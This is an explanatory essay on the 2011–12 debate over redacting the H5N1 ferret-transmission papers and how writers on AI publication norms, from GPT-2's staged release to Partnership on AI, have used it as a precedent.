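# The 2011–12 H5N1 Redaction Debate as a Precedent for Publishing AI Research

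## What did the US biosecurity board decide about the H5N1 papers, and why did it reverse itself?

The H5N1 redaction debate was a dispute in 2011 and 2012 over whether two journals should publish in full papers describing bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 a US government advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data needed to repeat the work. Its members called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. Three months later the board reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing both papers, which then appeared in full. Writers on artificial intelligence have since cited the episode in arguments about when to withhold research, code or trained models.

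### The board and its powers

The NSABB grew out of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. Scientists feared that the government would respond by censoring research, and several scientific societies pushed instead for self-regulation with the help of an expert panel, according to Scientific American's January 2012 report *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The government set up the board in 2004. It reviews a paper only when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asks it to, and it had reviewed just six by the start of 2012. Two of the six, reviewed in 2005, described the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The board cleared both for publication and asked only that the authors explain the benefits to public health.

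Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority to control publication or require changes. There was still informal pressure to follow its advice. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both H5N1 studies and houses the board, and Tu suggests in *Between Publishing and Perishing* that researchers and journals may have little leverage against a body so close to their main source of money. Tu also points out that redaction had no settled place in US policy. Under a 1985 directive, the government either leaves fundamental research open or classifies it, and the board proposed something in between.

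The board's central concept is dual-use research of concern. Almost any work on microbes is "dual use", since someone could turn it to harm. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) defines the narrower term as research that can reasonably be expected, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The label is not a ban, and the board thinks scientists should carry out most such research and can publish it responsibly. Few projects carry the label. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded the H5N1 work, told the hearing recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Biological Security* (2012) that out of 381 outside grantees and contractors, his institute had put 10 projects in this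 category, seven of them on influenza.

### The two studies

H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but 339 of the 576 human cases recorded since 2003 had ended in death. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) explains that this fatality rate of about 60% is disputed because it leaves out infected people who never saw a doctor. Before 2011, it was unclear whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals.

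Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. The risks differed because Fouchier's team altered the wild bird flu virus itself, while Kawaoka's worked with a less virulent strain. Both studies used few animals, and neither could show how such a virus would behave in humans.

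### From redaction to full publication

Fouchier announced his result at an influenza meeting in Malta in September 2011, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The manuscripts reached the White House's national security staff, who raised their concerns with HHS, which then consulted the board. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, describes this route in *H5N1* and recalls hundreds of hours of closed discussion.

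In November 2011 the board's members agreed unanimously that the papers should not appear in full. Paul Keim, the acting chair, wrote in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012) that the decision to recommend redaction passed on a split vote, though accounts such as Holtcamp's report that vote as unanimous. NIH announced the recommendation on 20 December. *Science* would accept it only if the government produced a written plan for getting the missing details to scientists who needed them, which the government never did.

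On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012). They would stop making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and would not experiment with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. The pause lasted a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The participants read both the full and the redacted versions under tight security. They concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers and that full disclosure would be better for public health, once the work had been explained to the public and the laboratories' safety had been reviewed. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints their report and the board's statements.

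HHS reconvened the board on 29 and 30 March. Members read the revised manuscripts, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NIH announced on 20 April that the HHS Secretary and the NIH director had accepted both recommendations.

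The Dutch government holds that export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. In early April it told Fouchier that he still needed a licence to publish and could face up to six years in prison if he published without one. Fouchier at first said he would ignore the demand, then applied. CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that he had the licence by 27 April. A Dutch court later backed the government's position, but an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. *Nature* put Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

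### The argument over redaction

The case for redaction started from the size of the worst outcome, which made even a small chance of misuse a serious concern. The board's members wrote in January 2012 that if H5N1 became able to spread between people and stayed as lethal as it was, the world could face a catastrophe for which it was not prepared. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, gave the Senate committee rough numbers. Seasonal flu infects 10 to 20% of the world's population each year. A strain that spread as well and killed at the recorded H5N1 rate would endanger hundreds of millions of people, and one a hundred times less lethal would still endanger millions.

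Publication is also irreversible, whereas a journal can release a withheld method later, perhaps after better vaccines and drugs exist. The NSABB made a similar point in November 2012, when it wrote that a delay might be appropriate until countermeasures were widely available.

Redaction seemed to offer most of the benefit of publication at a fraction of the risk. Everyone would learn that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which governments needed to know to prepare, and the papers would omit only the details needed to repeat the experiments. This works if the benefit comes from the conclusion and the danger from the details.

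Opponents of redaction argued that the details were useful for public health. Laboratories that track bird flu could check their samples for the genetic changes the two teams had found, and so might catch a dangerous strain early. The same data might help officials decide which vaccines to develop and stockpile. Opponents also doubted that redaction would hide much. The Geneva participants noted that the methods were not new and that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts without much difficulty. According to Tu, many people outside the two laboratories already knew the results. Tu quotes the Rutgers microbiologist Richard Ebright, who called publication controls "utterly futile" even though he thought nobody should have done the research.

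The surveillance argument was probably weaker in the short run than its supporters suggested. Inglesby told the senators that few countries collected genetic data on bird flu, that laboratories analysed very little of it in real time, and that infected flocks would be culled regardless of which mutations the virus carried. He also thought vaccine makers did not need this research. Fauci largely granted the point about present surveillance and replied that knowledge becomes more useful as it accumulates. That is a fair defence of doing the research, but a less convincing reason to print every detail at once, since publication could be delayed somewhat without losing a benefit that was still years away.

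### Why the board changed its mind

The March majority reasoned that the revised papers did not appear to give anyone the means to do harm in the near term, that the data could help surveillance and pandemic planning, and that withholding the data could damage the international cooperation that flu monitoring depends on. The board had also noted that both teams worked under rigorous safety conditions, though it had known this since the first review.

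Before reversing itself, the board saw unpublished data on the virus's behavior in the field, and one of the authors clarified that the modified virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways. Ferrets that caught it through the air survived. Fauci said many people had believed the opposite. But wild H5N1 also kills ferrets when researchers deliver it directly, so Inglesby saw no evidence that the engineered virus would be milder in humans than the wild virus. The six dissenters heard the same clarification and still judged Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling" for someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted that viruses in nature would follow the laboratory's path, and worried that watching for these mutations could distract from more important ones.

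The revisions to the manuscripts only partly explain the board's reversal. The authors added information and clarified the existing text rather than cutting the papers down to a safe version, and the board voted to publish them with data and methods included.

BBC's *Bird flu 'censorship' decision* reported that when the board defended its first recommendation, Keim explained why it wanted Kawaoka's paper redacted even though the virus in it was not highly pathogenic. The members therefore knew the main reassuring fact that winter, so something other than the virus's lethality must have changed before they moved from unanimously opposing full publication to unanimously supporting it.

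The classified briefing is one possible reason for the reversal. Keim testified that it left many members with the impression that full publication would not appreciably raise the risk of misuse, while holding back was likely to have undesirable political consequences. When asked what he meant, he told the senators that some international agreements on influenza were very fragile. The intelligence assessment was evidence of a sort, but the board received only its conclusion, without the data behind it.

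The other reason is that the board's options had changed. In December the members could choose redaction as a middle course between full publication and none. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that by March the government had found no workable way to share redacted details with selected scientists, and officials had in effect ruled out redaction. Kenneth Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". A member could therefore have voted first for redaction and later for full publication without thinking the papers any less dangerous.

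Keim said most of those who voted in March to publish the papers were still troubled by the research, so the votes should not be read as a finding that the papers were safe. A new federal policy on overseeing such work, issued during the meeting, may have made the decision easier to accept. The NSABB later wrote that assessments of this kind come down to "informed but subjective judgments".

### Osterholm's complaint

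Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the six dissenters, thought the second review had been unfair. He wrote to NIH on 12 April 2012 that officials had designed the agenda and the list of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". The letter leaked, and CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes it in detail, though Osterholm's centre publishes that outlet.

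He complained that officials had looked for a way out of a difficult situation and had not weighed the risks and benefits properly, though he did not allege a sinister motive. He objected that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research themselves and had a stake in the answer, and that nobody from front-line H5N1 control was there to test the surveillance claims. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, partly because it ignored the possibility that irresponsible researchers would repeat the experiments in poorly protected laboratories. He also said the decision had only "kicked the can down the road", because Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result that would raise the same problem.

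NIH rejected nearly all of this. Amy Patterson, the official Osterholm had written to, answered on 25 April, and CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarises her reply. She wrote that the board's task had been to judge the revised manuscripts, not to reconsider the old ones. She also said that members had received a draft agenda on 21 March and that Osterholm had sent no comments. According to her, a US Department of Agriculture official and a senior WHO official had covered surveillance, and many members had found the briefing thorough. Osterholm said he had recommended independent experts whom NIH did not invite, but Patterson said NIH had received no such suggestions.

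Keim's answer to the Senate committee is more useful than either letter because he defended the outcome while conceding part of the criticism. He agreed that the witness list was biased, since the main speakers were the investigators, who wanted their work in print. But he thought experienced scientists could allow for that, and noted that the members had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. He was less comfortable with the intelligence briefing. He said the members had to take it largely on faith, were perhaps "a little bit naive" in that setting, and could not examine the basis for the assessment, which he believed greatly affected their decisions. Fauci disagreed with Osterholm here and said he trusted the intelligence community to tell the board what it needed to know. None of this shows that a different agenda would have changed the result, but the board could not check one of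 the most important influences on its reversal, and outsiders still cannot see it.

### The remedy that nobody tried

Both papers were published with their methods by the end of June 2012, so redaction was never tested. The episode therefore cannot show whether leaving out the details would have prevented misuse, or whether specialists would have filled in the gaps as easily as the Geneva participants expected.

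## Who has compared AI publication with the H5N1 episode, and what did they say?

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced a new language model, GPT-2, and described how well it worked, but withheld the full model and the data and code behind it. This was close to what the NSABB had proposed for the flu papers. The decision set off a long argument about publication norms, a research field's shared expectations about what to release, when, and to whom. Some participants compared the problem with H5N1. Others mentioned biology only in passing, and much of the early debate drew on computer security instead.

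### The GPT-2 release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue in the same style for several paragraphs, though a good result often took a few tries. In *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, OpenAI said it would release a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but not the full model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

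OpenAI said it was not sure this was the right decision. It did not expect to keep the technology secret, and knew that some researchers could reproduce the model and release it themselves. Withholding the weights would limit how many organisations could do so at first, and would give the field time to discuss the consequences.

In May it adopted staged release, which means releasing successively larger versions of a model and checking for misuse between stages. It released the four versions over nine months, with size measured by the number of parameters, or individual weights.

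| 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Template legal agreement for sharing models, first version of a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, code for a better detector |

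OpenAI also gave four research groups early access to the larger models, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in the company's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output. Under the standard agreement, partners could not share the model or use it commercially. They had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

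This was restricted access, which the US government had never managed to arrange for the H5N1 details. Arranging it was slow even with four partners. Solaiman and colleagues report that the negotiations were extensive, that they found no standard agreement that would suit everyone, and that each added partner raises the chance of a leak.

The partners' results partly supported OpenAI's fears. In the Cornell study, people rated hand-picked fake news stories from the two largest models credible about 75% of the time, roughly as often as real *New York Times* articles. The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly began to produce text reflecting each ideology.

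But OpenAI found very little misuse. Its staff watched public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, but this talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. They found no clear sharing of malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues call this minimal evidence of misuse and warn that governments and sophisticated criminals would be harder to observe. It is weak evidence on whether withholding worked, because there would be little misuse if the delay succeeded or if the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI had also released only the smaller versions for most of the period.

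By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five outside groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy of the full model but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a similar model that month, partly to show that it could be done. Capable outsiders therefore undid the restriction in about six months, before OpenAI released the full model.

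### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Machine-learning researchers expected one another to share results openly, and many disliked OpenAI's decision. Crootof (2019) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. Others said it had betrayed its mission and should call itself "ClosedAI".

A more substantial objection was that openness helps people defend themselves. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) collected several versions of it, partly through interviews. Rowan Zellers and his team at the University of Washington had built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat. Zellers argued that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to know what they were facing. Richard Socher, chief scientist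 at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that researchers therefore needed access to them. Gokaslan objected that the delay was too long, since people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

In practice, developers were more cautious than some of these arguments implied they should be. Zellers's team at first gave the larger versions of Grover only to researchers who asked by email, and published them several months later. The companies Hugging Face and AI21 Labs also held back larger models of their own.

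Zellers's team reported that Grover could detect its own output with 92% accuracy, and offered this as a reason to release such models. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release helps defenders, but replied that it also enables misuse and that no detector is foolproof. OpenAI's best detector reached about 95% accuracy, while the company thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. OpenAI had good reason not to rely on detection, because a detector with a 5% error rate would wrongly flag many human writers on a large platform.

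OpenAI had a weaker answer to the charge that withholding the model was futile. By November, Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy would no longer work, because the company had described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated people could replicate the rest. They defended the nine-month delay as time to analyze risks and for the public to adapt. That is consistent with what OpenAI had said in February, but the benefit is hard to measure because nobody knows how much the public adapted.

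OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered those who compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, an earlier tool for making fakes. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Crootof, a law professor, took a middle position. She accepted that there is reason for caution because publication can't be undone, but thought that a strict rule of caution would block useful work, because nobody can predict every harm. She wanted factors such as the size, likelihood and permanence of a harm to be weighed against the benefits of publishing, but left open whether the researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should do this.

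Her main worry about such norms was that a company might overstate a danger to justify secrecy that served its own interests. She thought a company could reduce this suspicion by explaining what its system can do and why it was holding the system back, so that outsiders could judge whether the reasons were credible. This helps only if outsiders can check the company's description. They could check GPT-2 because several groups had built copies, but a model that few others can afford to train is much harder to check.

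Later releases made the motives harder to separate. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3, the much more capable successor to GPT-2, only through a paid service that ran on its own computers, and said that one reason was to fund its research. Companies still delay models on safety grounds. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a case from August 2026.

### Passing references to biology

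OpenAI did not cite H5N1 to justify its decision. In its February post, it said only that "biotechnology and cybersecurity" have long had debates about responsible publication. The main text of the November report does not discuss the flu papers either. Its publication advice comes closest to biology in suggesting that AI companies could vet researchers once for several models, as some projects do for genetic data.

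Crootof likewise names nuclear research, the life sciences and cryptography as fields that AI researchers could learn from, but she doesn't discuss a case from any of them. OpenAI had thanked her and Dafoe for comments on a draft of its February post.

People debating AI publication borrowed from computer security rather than influenza research. Shevlane and Dafoe show that both OpenAI and its critics did this. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", which means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics used arguments from the same field, such as the claim that secrecy does not protect a system. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this borrowing tilted the debate towards openness, because software makers can usually fix a flaw quickly once they know about it. They urged AI researchers to consider a wider range of fields. They mention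 influenza researchers once, as a group that is often more secretive than people who look for software flaws, but do not discuss the 2011–12 dispute.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and research groups, returned to H5N1 several times, but it started with computer security, as nearly everyone else did. In early March 2019 it held a dinner with OpenAI, which Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* The guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish a hypothetical breakthrough, such as a system that finds software flaws automatically.

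They doubted that one company could do more than delay a result by months or years, because other laboratories might publish the same thing. A delay would therefore be useful only if someone used it to prepare defences. Many also thought it was easier to change a project at the design stage than to suppress its results.

A later survey of 20 researchers found no agreement on what the norm should be. One group favoured openness in almost all cases, another favoured review before publication, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. The researchers agreed that if the field restricted openness at all, every organisation should follow the same rules.

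The Partnership on AI mentions H5N1 on the web page for the project that followed. It writes that in 2012 *Nature* considered redacting part of a paper on how bird flu spreads between mammals. It lists this beside a 2018 paper on making horsepox, which microbiologists feared could help someone recreate smallpox, and a 2019 call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. The summary omits the NSABB and the more contentious paper in *Science*. The organisation concludes from the biological cases only that biology has not settled the question.

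The same page explains why the computer-security model fits AI badly. Someone who finds a software bug can tell the company that maintains the software, but nobody is responsible for fixing people's tendency to believe a realistic fake video. The page also lists the parts of an AI project that researchers could release separately: the findings, data, code, trained model, and an interface for using the model.

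In one of its imagined failures, an organisation misjudges which parts of its work are safe to publish, and a student rebuilds the system from the published parts. This resembles the objection to redacting the flu papers. In another imagined failure, a company uses responsible publication as an excuse to protect its intellectual property, which is Crootof's worry about pretext. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) contributed a separate report to the project, based partly on two workshops in May 2020.

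Partnership on AI made the most direct comparison in December 2020, in *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets*. Its May 2021 white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, cites the article to support the points that the NSABB reversed its position on redaction and that people in fields such as biosecurity widely accept that researchers bear some responsibility for the effects of their work.

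Most of the white paper's six recommendations concern habits, such as researchers discussing possible harms in their papers and research leaders considering those harms when a project begins. The last recommendation, which is closest to the H5N1 case, is that conferences and journals set up a separate review, with experts from several fields, for papers that seem dangerous. Those reviewers could redact part of a paper, release the work in stages, or give the code only to vetted people. The Partnership on AI wanted this to be rare, and it warned against relying only on the risks that authors disclose, because authors would then have a reason to hide the serious ones.

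The white paper also encourages the AI community to explore whether it needs an advisory body like the NSABB. The organisation hoped the field would act without waiting for a disaster like the attacks of 2001. It cautioned that the NSABB is American, so other countries would need equivalents. It also considered the board's effectiveness unclear, because the board withdrew its advice on redaction before anyone could see whether the journals would follow it.

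Both points are fair, but the second understates the problem. The white paper says the reversal came after the researchers submitted a revised manuscript, but does not mention that officials had failed to find a way to share the redacted details. An AI board that copied the NSABB could therefore give sensible advice that nobody was able to carry out.

### Academic papers that use the case

Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, use Fouchier's work to ask who should decide what researchers may publish. They start from a 2019 conference paper on a system that predicts prison sentences from Chinese court records. The conference had given its reviewers no way to rule on the ethics of such a paper. In discussing the H5N1 case, they concentrate on the Dutch demand for an export licence and do not mention the NSABB's recommendation.

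This suits their question, since the Dutch government had legal power and the American board could only advise. They take the comparison no further. They note that algorithms are unlikely to spread like a virus or to kill, and that export controls do not cover algorithms. They also count Fouchier's work among "censored" research, which is misleading because *Science* published it in full.

Leins and colleagues discuss GPT-2 separately. They praise OpenAI for studying the model's effects during the staged release, but note that it did so voluntarily and that many institutions lack the resources to do the same. They suggest that authors who release code or models should include a structured risk assessment. They doubt that their own professional association has the resources to act as an ethical gatekeeper, or that it should try.

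Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, want regulators to apply the biosecurity concept of dual-use research of concern to AI. They quote a definition of dual use from Koplin (2023) that covers any technology people could use for good or bad purposes, but reject it as too broad because it would include a kitchen knife. They look instead for a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

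One objection to applying rules for dangerous germs to AI is that the germs usually exist in nature, whereas people build AI systems. Grinbaum and Adomaitis reply that the modified H5N1 viruses did not exist in nature either, because scientists made them for research. This is a reasonable answer, but it does not show that the two technologies are alike in other ways that matter for publication.

They then translate the NSABB's seven categories of worrying experiment into AI terms. Where the board listed work that makes a germ more harmful, they list models that produce persuasive disinformation or improve cyberattacks. Where it listed work that defeats immunity, they list models that have outpaced fact-checking and other tools for spotting artificial content. Some of these translations are loose. A laboratory can test whether a vaccine has stopped working, but the gap between language models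 and fact-checkers is a general trend that no single experiment causes.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also make the categories much wider. They conclude that powerful generative AI research as a whole should carry the label, whereas few projects in biology do. A label that covers a whole field may still draw political attention to AI, which is one of the benefits they hope for, but editors cannot use it to decide which papers to hold back.

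## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Anyone deciding what to hold back has to know which part of a piece of work is dangerous. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2011), offers a way to identify that part. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

### Data, ideas and attention

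Bostrom separates these hazards partly by what gets passed on. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a well-prepared person can work out the rest. Sometimes just learning that something is possible helps. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and public worry about one of them makes the search easier.

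Redacting the flu papers would have dealt only with the data hazard. The idea that H5N1 could adapt to mammals became public as soon as Fouchier spoke in Malta, and the dispute then gave it months of publicity. So redaction could help only against people who lacked the details and could not work them out. OpenAI was in much the same position with GPT-2, having published the idea and withheld the weights.

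Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, adapt these categories to machine learning and add the product hazard, software that people can use for harm with hardly any skill. They class models, code and training data as data hazards, which help people with some technical ability. The flu papers contained nothing like a finished product. Ovadya and Whittlestone also point out that the remedies can conflict. Keeping quiet about voice cloning avoids alerting criminals, but phone companies may not build defences until the public is worried.

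Bostrom's paper does not discuss H5N1, and he had a draft of it in 2009, before the dispute. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) opens with a very similar invented case in which scientists accidentally make an airborne form of HIV, most of them think publication is too risky, and one mentions it at a conference. Its main text doesn't discuss the flu papers either, but its reference list includes two 2012 articles about H5N1, one of them co-written by Osterholm.

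*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) discusses the episode as one of three case studies. It inaccurately states that the NSABB recommended against publishing the papers, when the board proposed redacting them. Its most useful idea is to count nature as one of the "bad actors". Fuller disclosure helps a person who wants to misuse the virus, but secrecy makes it harder to watch for a natural strain evolving the same way.

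### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several well-meaning groups hold the same dangerous result, and each decides for itself whether release is safe. The result becomes public if any one of them releases it, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N groups has an independent chance p of wrongly judging release safe, the chance that at least one releases the result is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 10%, that chance is about 41% for five groups and about 65% for ten.

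Bostrom and colleagues want each group to be more reluctant to act alone than its own judgement suggests. For example, everyone able to release the result could decide by majority vote. Three of the same five groups would then have to make the mistake at once, and the chance of that is below 1%.

These figures depend on the groups making their mistakes independently. Groups that read the same evidence and talk to one another will often be wrong together. If they were always wrong together, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10% with or without a vote.

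The formula also applies only when release is in fact a mistake. When release would do good, it helps to have many groups able to act. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, builds on that concession. The argument is fair for whistleblowing but less reassuring for weapon instructions, where one wrong decision could kill many people.

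The unilateralist's curse fits only part of the H5N1 episode. Fouchier's team decided on its own to present the work in Malta, but the two journals then waited for the board's advice. The opposite problem arises when any one party can block a release, because the most pessimistic party then decides. The Dutch government came close to having that power over Fouchier's paper. AI fits the curse more closely, because several companies can build similar systems and each decides whether to publish its own.

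### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to judge whether publishing a result would help attackers, who want to misuse it, more than defenders. The first step is to consider counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would get the knowledge even without publication. They might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the possibility that another research group would publish it, because if every group reasoned that someone else would publish soon, nobody would ever hold back. They instead tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

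To apply published knowledge, attackers would have to notice it, understand it and obtain whatever else the work requires. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it.

The same questions then apply to defenders: whether they would have known anyway, whether they can use the information, and how many more people would start working on a defence. An effective defence must also exist and reach the people who need it. Both are usually true of software, because companies can send out fixes automatically. But in 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system.

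Shevlane and Dafoe treat the result as one input to a decision, because it leaves out the other benefits of open science. They did not apply these steps to the flu papers or to a model from 2026, so the table's judgements on those are not theirs.

| Step | H5N1 papers | GPT-2 | Weights of a 2026 frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Expert virologists probably, most others not | Yes, within about six months | Few could train an equal, but they can usually download one some months later |
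| Could they apply it? | Only with a laboratory, the virus and training | Yes, with some programming | Yes, with enough computing power |
| What would defenders gain? | Mutations to look for, though surveillance was thin | Material for building detectors and studying misuse | Freedom to test and adapt the model, though many can already pay to use it |
| Does a defence exist? | Partly: culling, drugs and vaccines | Partly: detectors that make too many errors | For software flaws, often; for persuasion, hardly |
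| Can it spread in time? | Slowly, because factories must make it | Slowly, because people must change their habits | For software, quickly, but attackers are getting faster |

The last column depends heavily on the kind of misuse. Even with software, which looks like the best case for openness because a fix can reach everyone, attackers can act before the fix arrives. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The developers had published the fixes, which revealed the flaws. Defenders can use such models too, but they have to finish and distribute a fix, whereas an attacker needs only one computer that is still unprotected.

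### Where AI differs from the flu papers

A reader of Fouchier's paper still had to make the virus. Lewis and colleagues note that biologists seldom write down all the practical know-how behind an experiment, and that this may be an important barrier to misuse. Someone who has an AI model's weights needs only suitable computers to run it, and weights are most useful to people who could not afford to train a model. This is probably the most important difference, and it makes the case for withholding weights stronger than the case for redacting the papers.

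This difference matters less where the harm is physical, because someone who asks a model for help with a virus still needs a laboratory. But Lewis and colleagues warn that information is especially hazardous when it substitutes for something an attacker lacks, and a model that could coach a beginner through laboratory work might substitute for skills the beginner lacks.

A paper also reports one result, while people can use a model for thousands of purposes and can train it further. The NSABB could ask what someone might do with a particular set of mutations, but nobody can list everything people might do with a general-purpose model. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a related difficulty, the conflation problem, in which the aim of a whole research field may be open to misuse. For example, convincing computer dialogue is useful both for supporting people and for manipulating them. AI progress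 is also gradual, so it is hard to say which model is the first that is too dangerous to publish.

But the flu papers were less self-contained than this suggests, because other scientists could extend the methods and combine them with later work. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the composition problem, and it applies to both fields. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a line of research by what it is likely to lead to. For example, some people had dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but later models soon began to fix that. Their advice is good for biology too, though it requires reviewers to make forecasts that they may get badly wrong.

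The harms people feared from GPT-2 were diffuse and social. Machine-written propaganda, for example, might wear down trust over years. A flu pandemic would be a distinct event, and officials knew roughly what would help against it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. A government could at least have withheld the flu data until better vaccines existed, but OpenAI had no comparable milestone to wait for.

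Much of the worry about AI in 2026 concerns attacks on computers, which have identifiable victims and often a known fix. In this respect, frontier models resemble the H5N1 papers more closely than GPT-2 did.

AI companies can also make money from secrecy, which is why Crootof worried that they might use safety as a pretext for it. Virologists usually have an incentive to publish because, as Lewis and colleagues observe, universities rarely give scientists tenure for research they withhold. Bostrom's warning that restrictions on information have often served special interests therefore applies more to AI companies than to virologists.

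Secrecy can still be justified when it is also profitable, though, and the same problem arises in biology. In 2013, researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They published their papers but withheld the genetic sequence. Keim later wrote, in a comment that Lewis and colleagues quote, that it is unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives.

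### What the cases share

The botulinum case also shows how hard it is to separate useful details from dangerous ones. The sequence might have helped someone make the toxin, but other laboratories needed it to develop a treatment. When some of them obtained the strain, they found that an existing antitoxin worked after all. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it looked. The mutations in the flu papers could likewise be used for surveillance or for an attack, and Grover's weights could be used to write fake news or to detect it.

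The comparison holds only in part, because an AI company can let people use a model without giving them a copy, whereas a virologist has to see a list of mutations to use it. Most users of a model lose little if the company keeps the weights private, although some research requires access to them.

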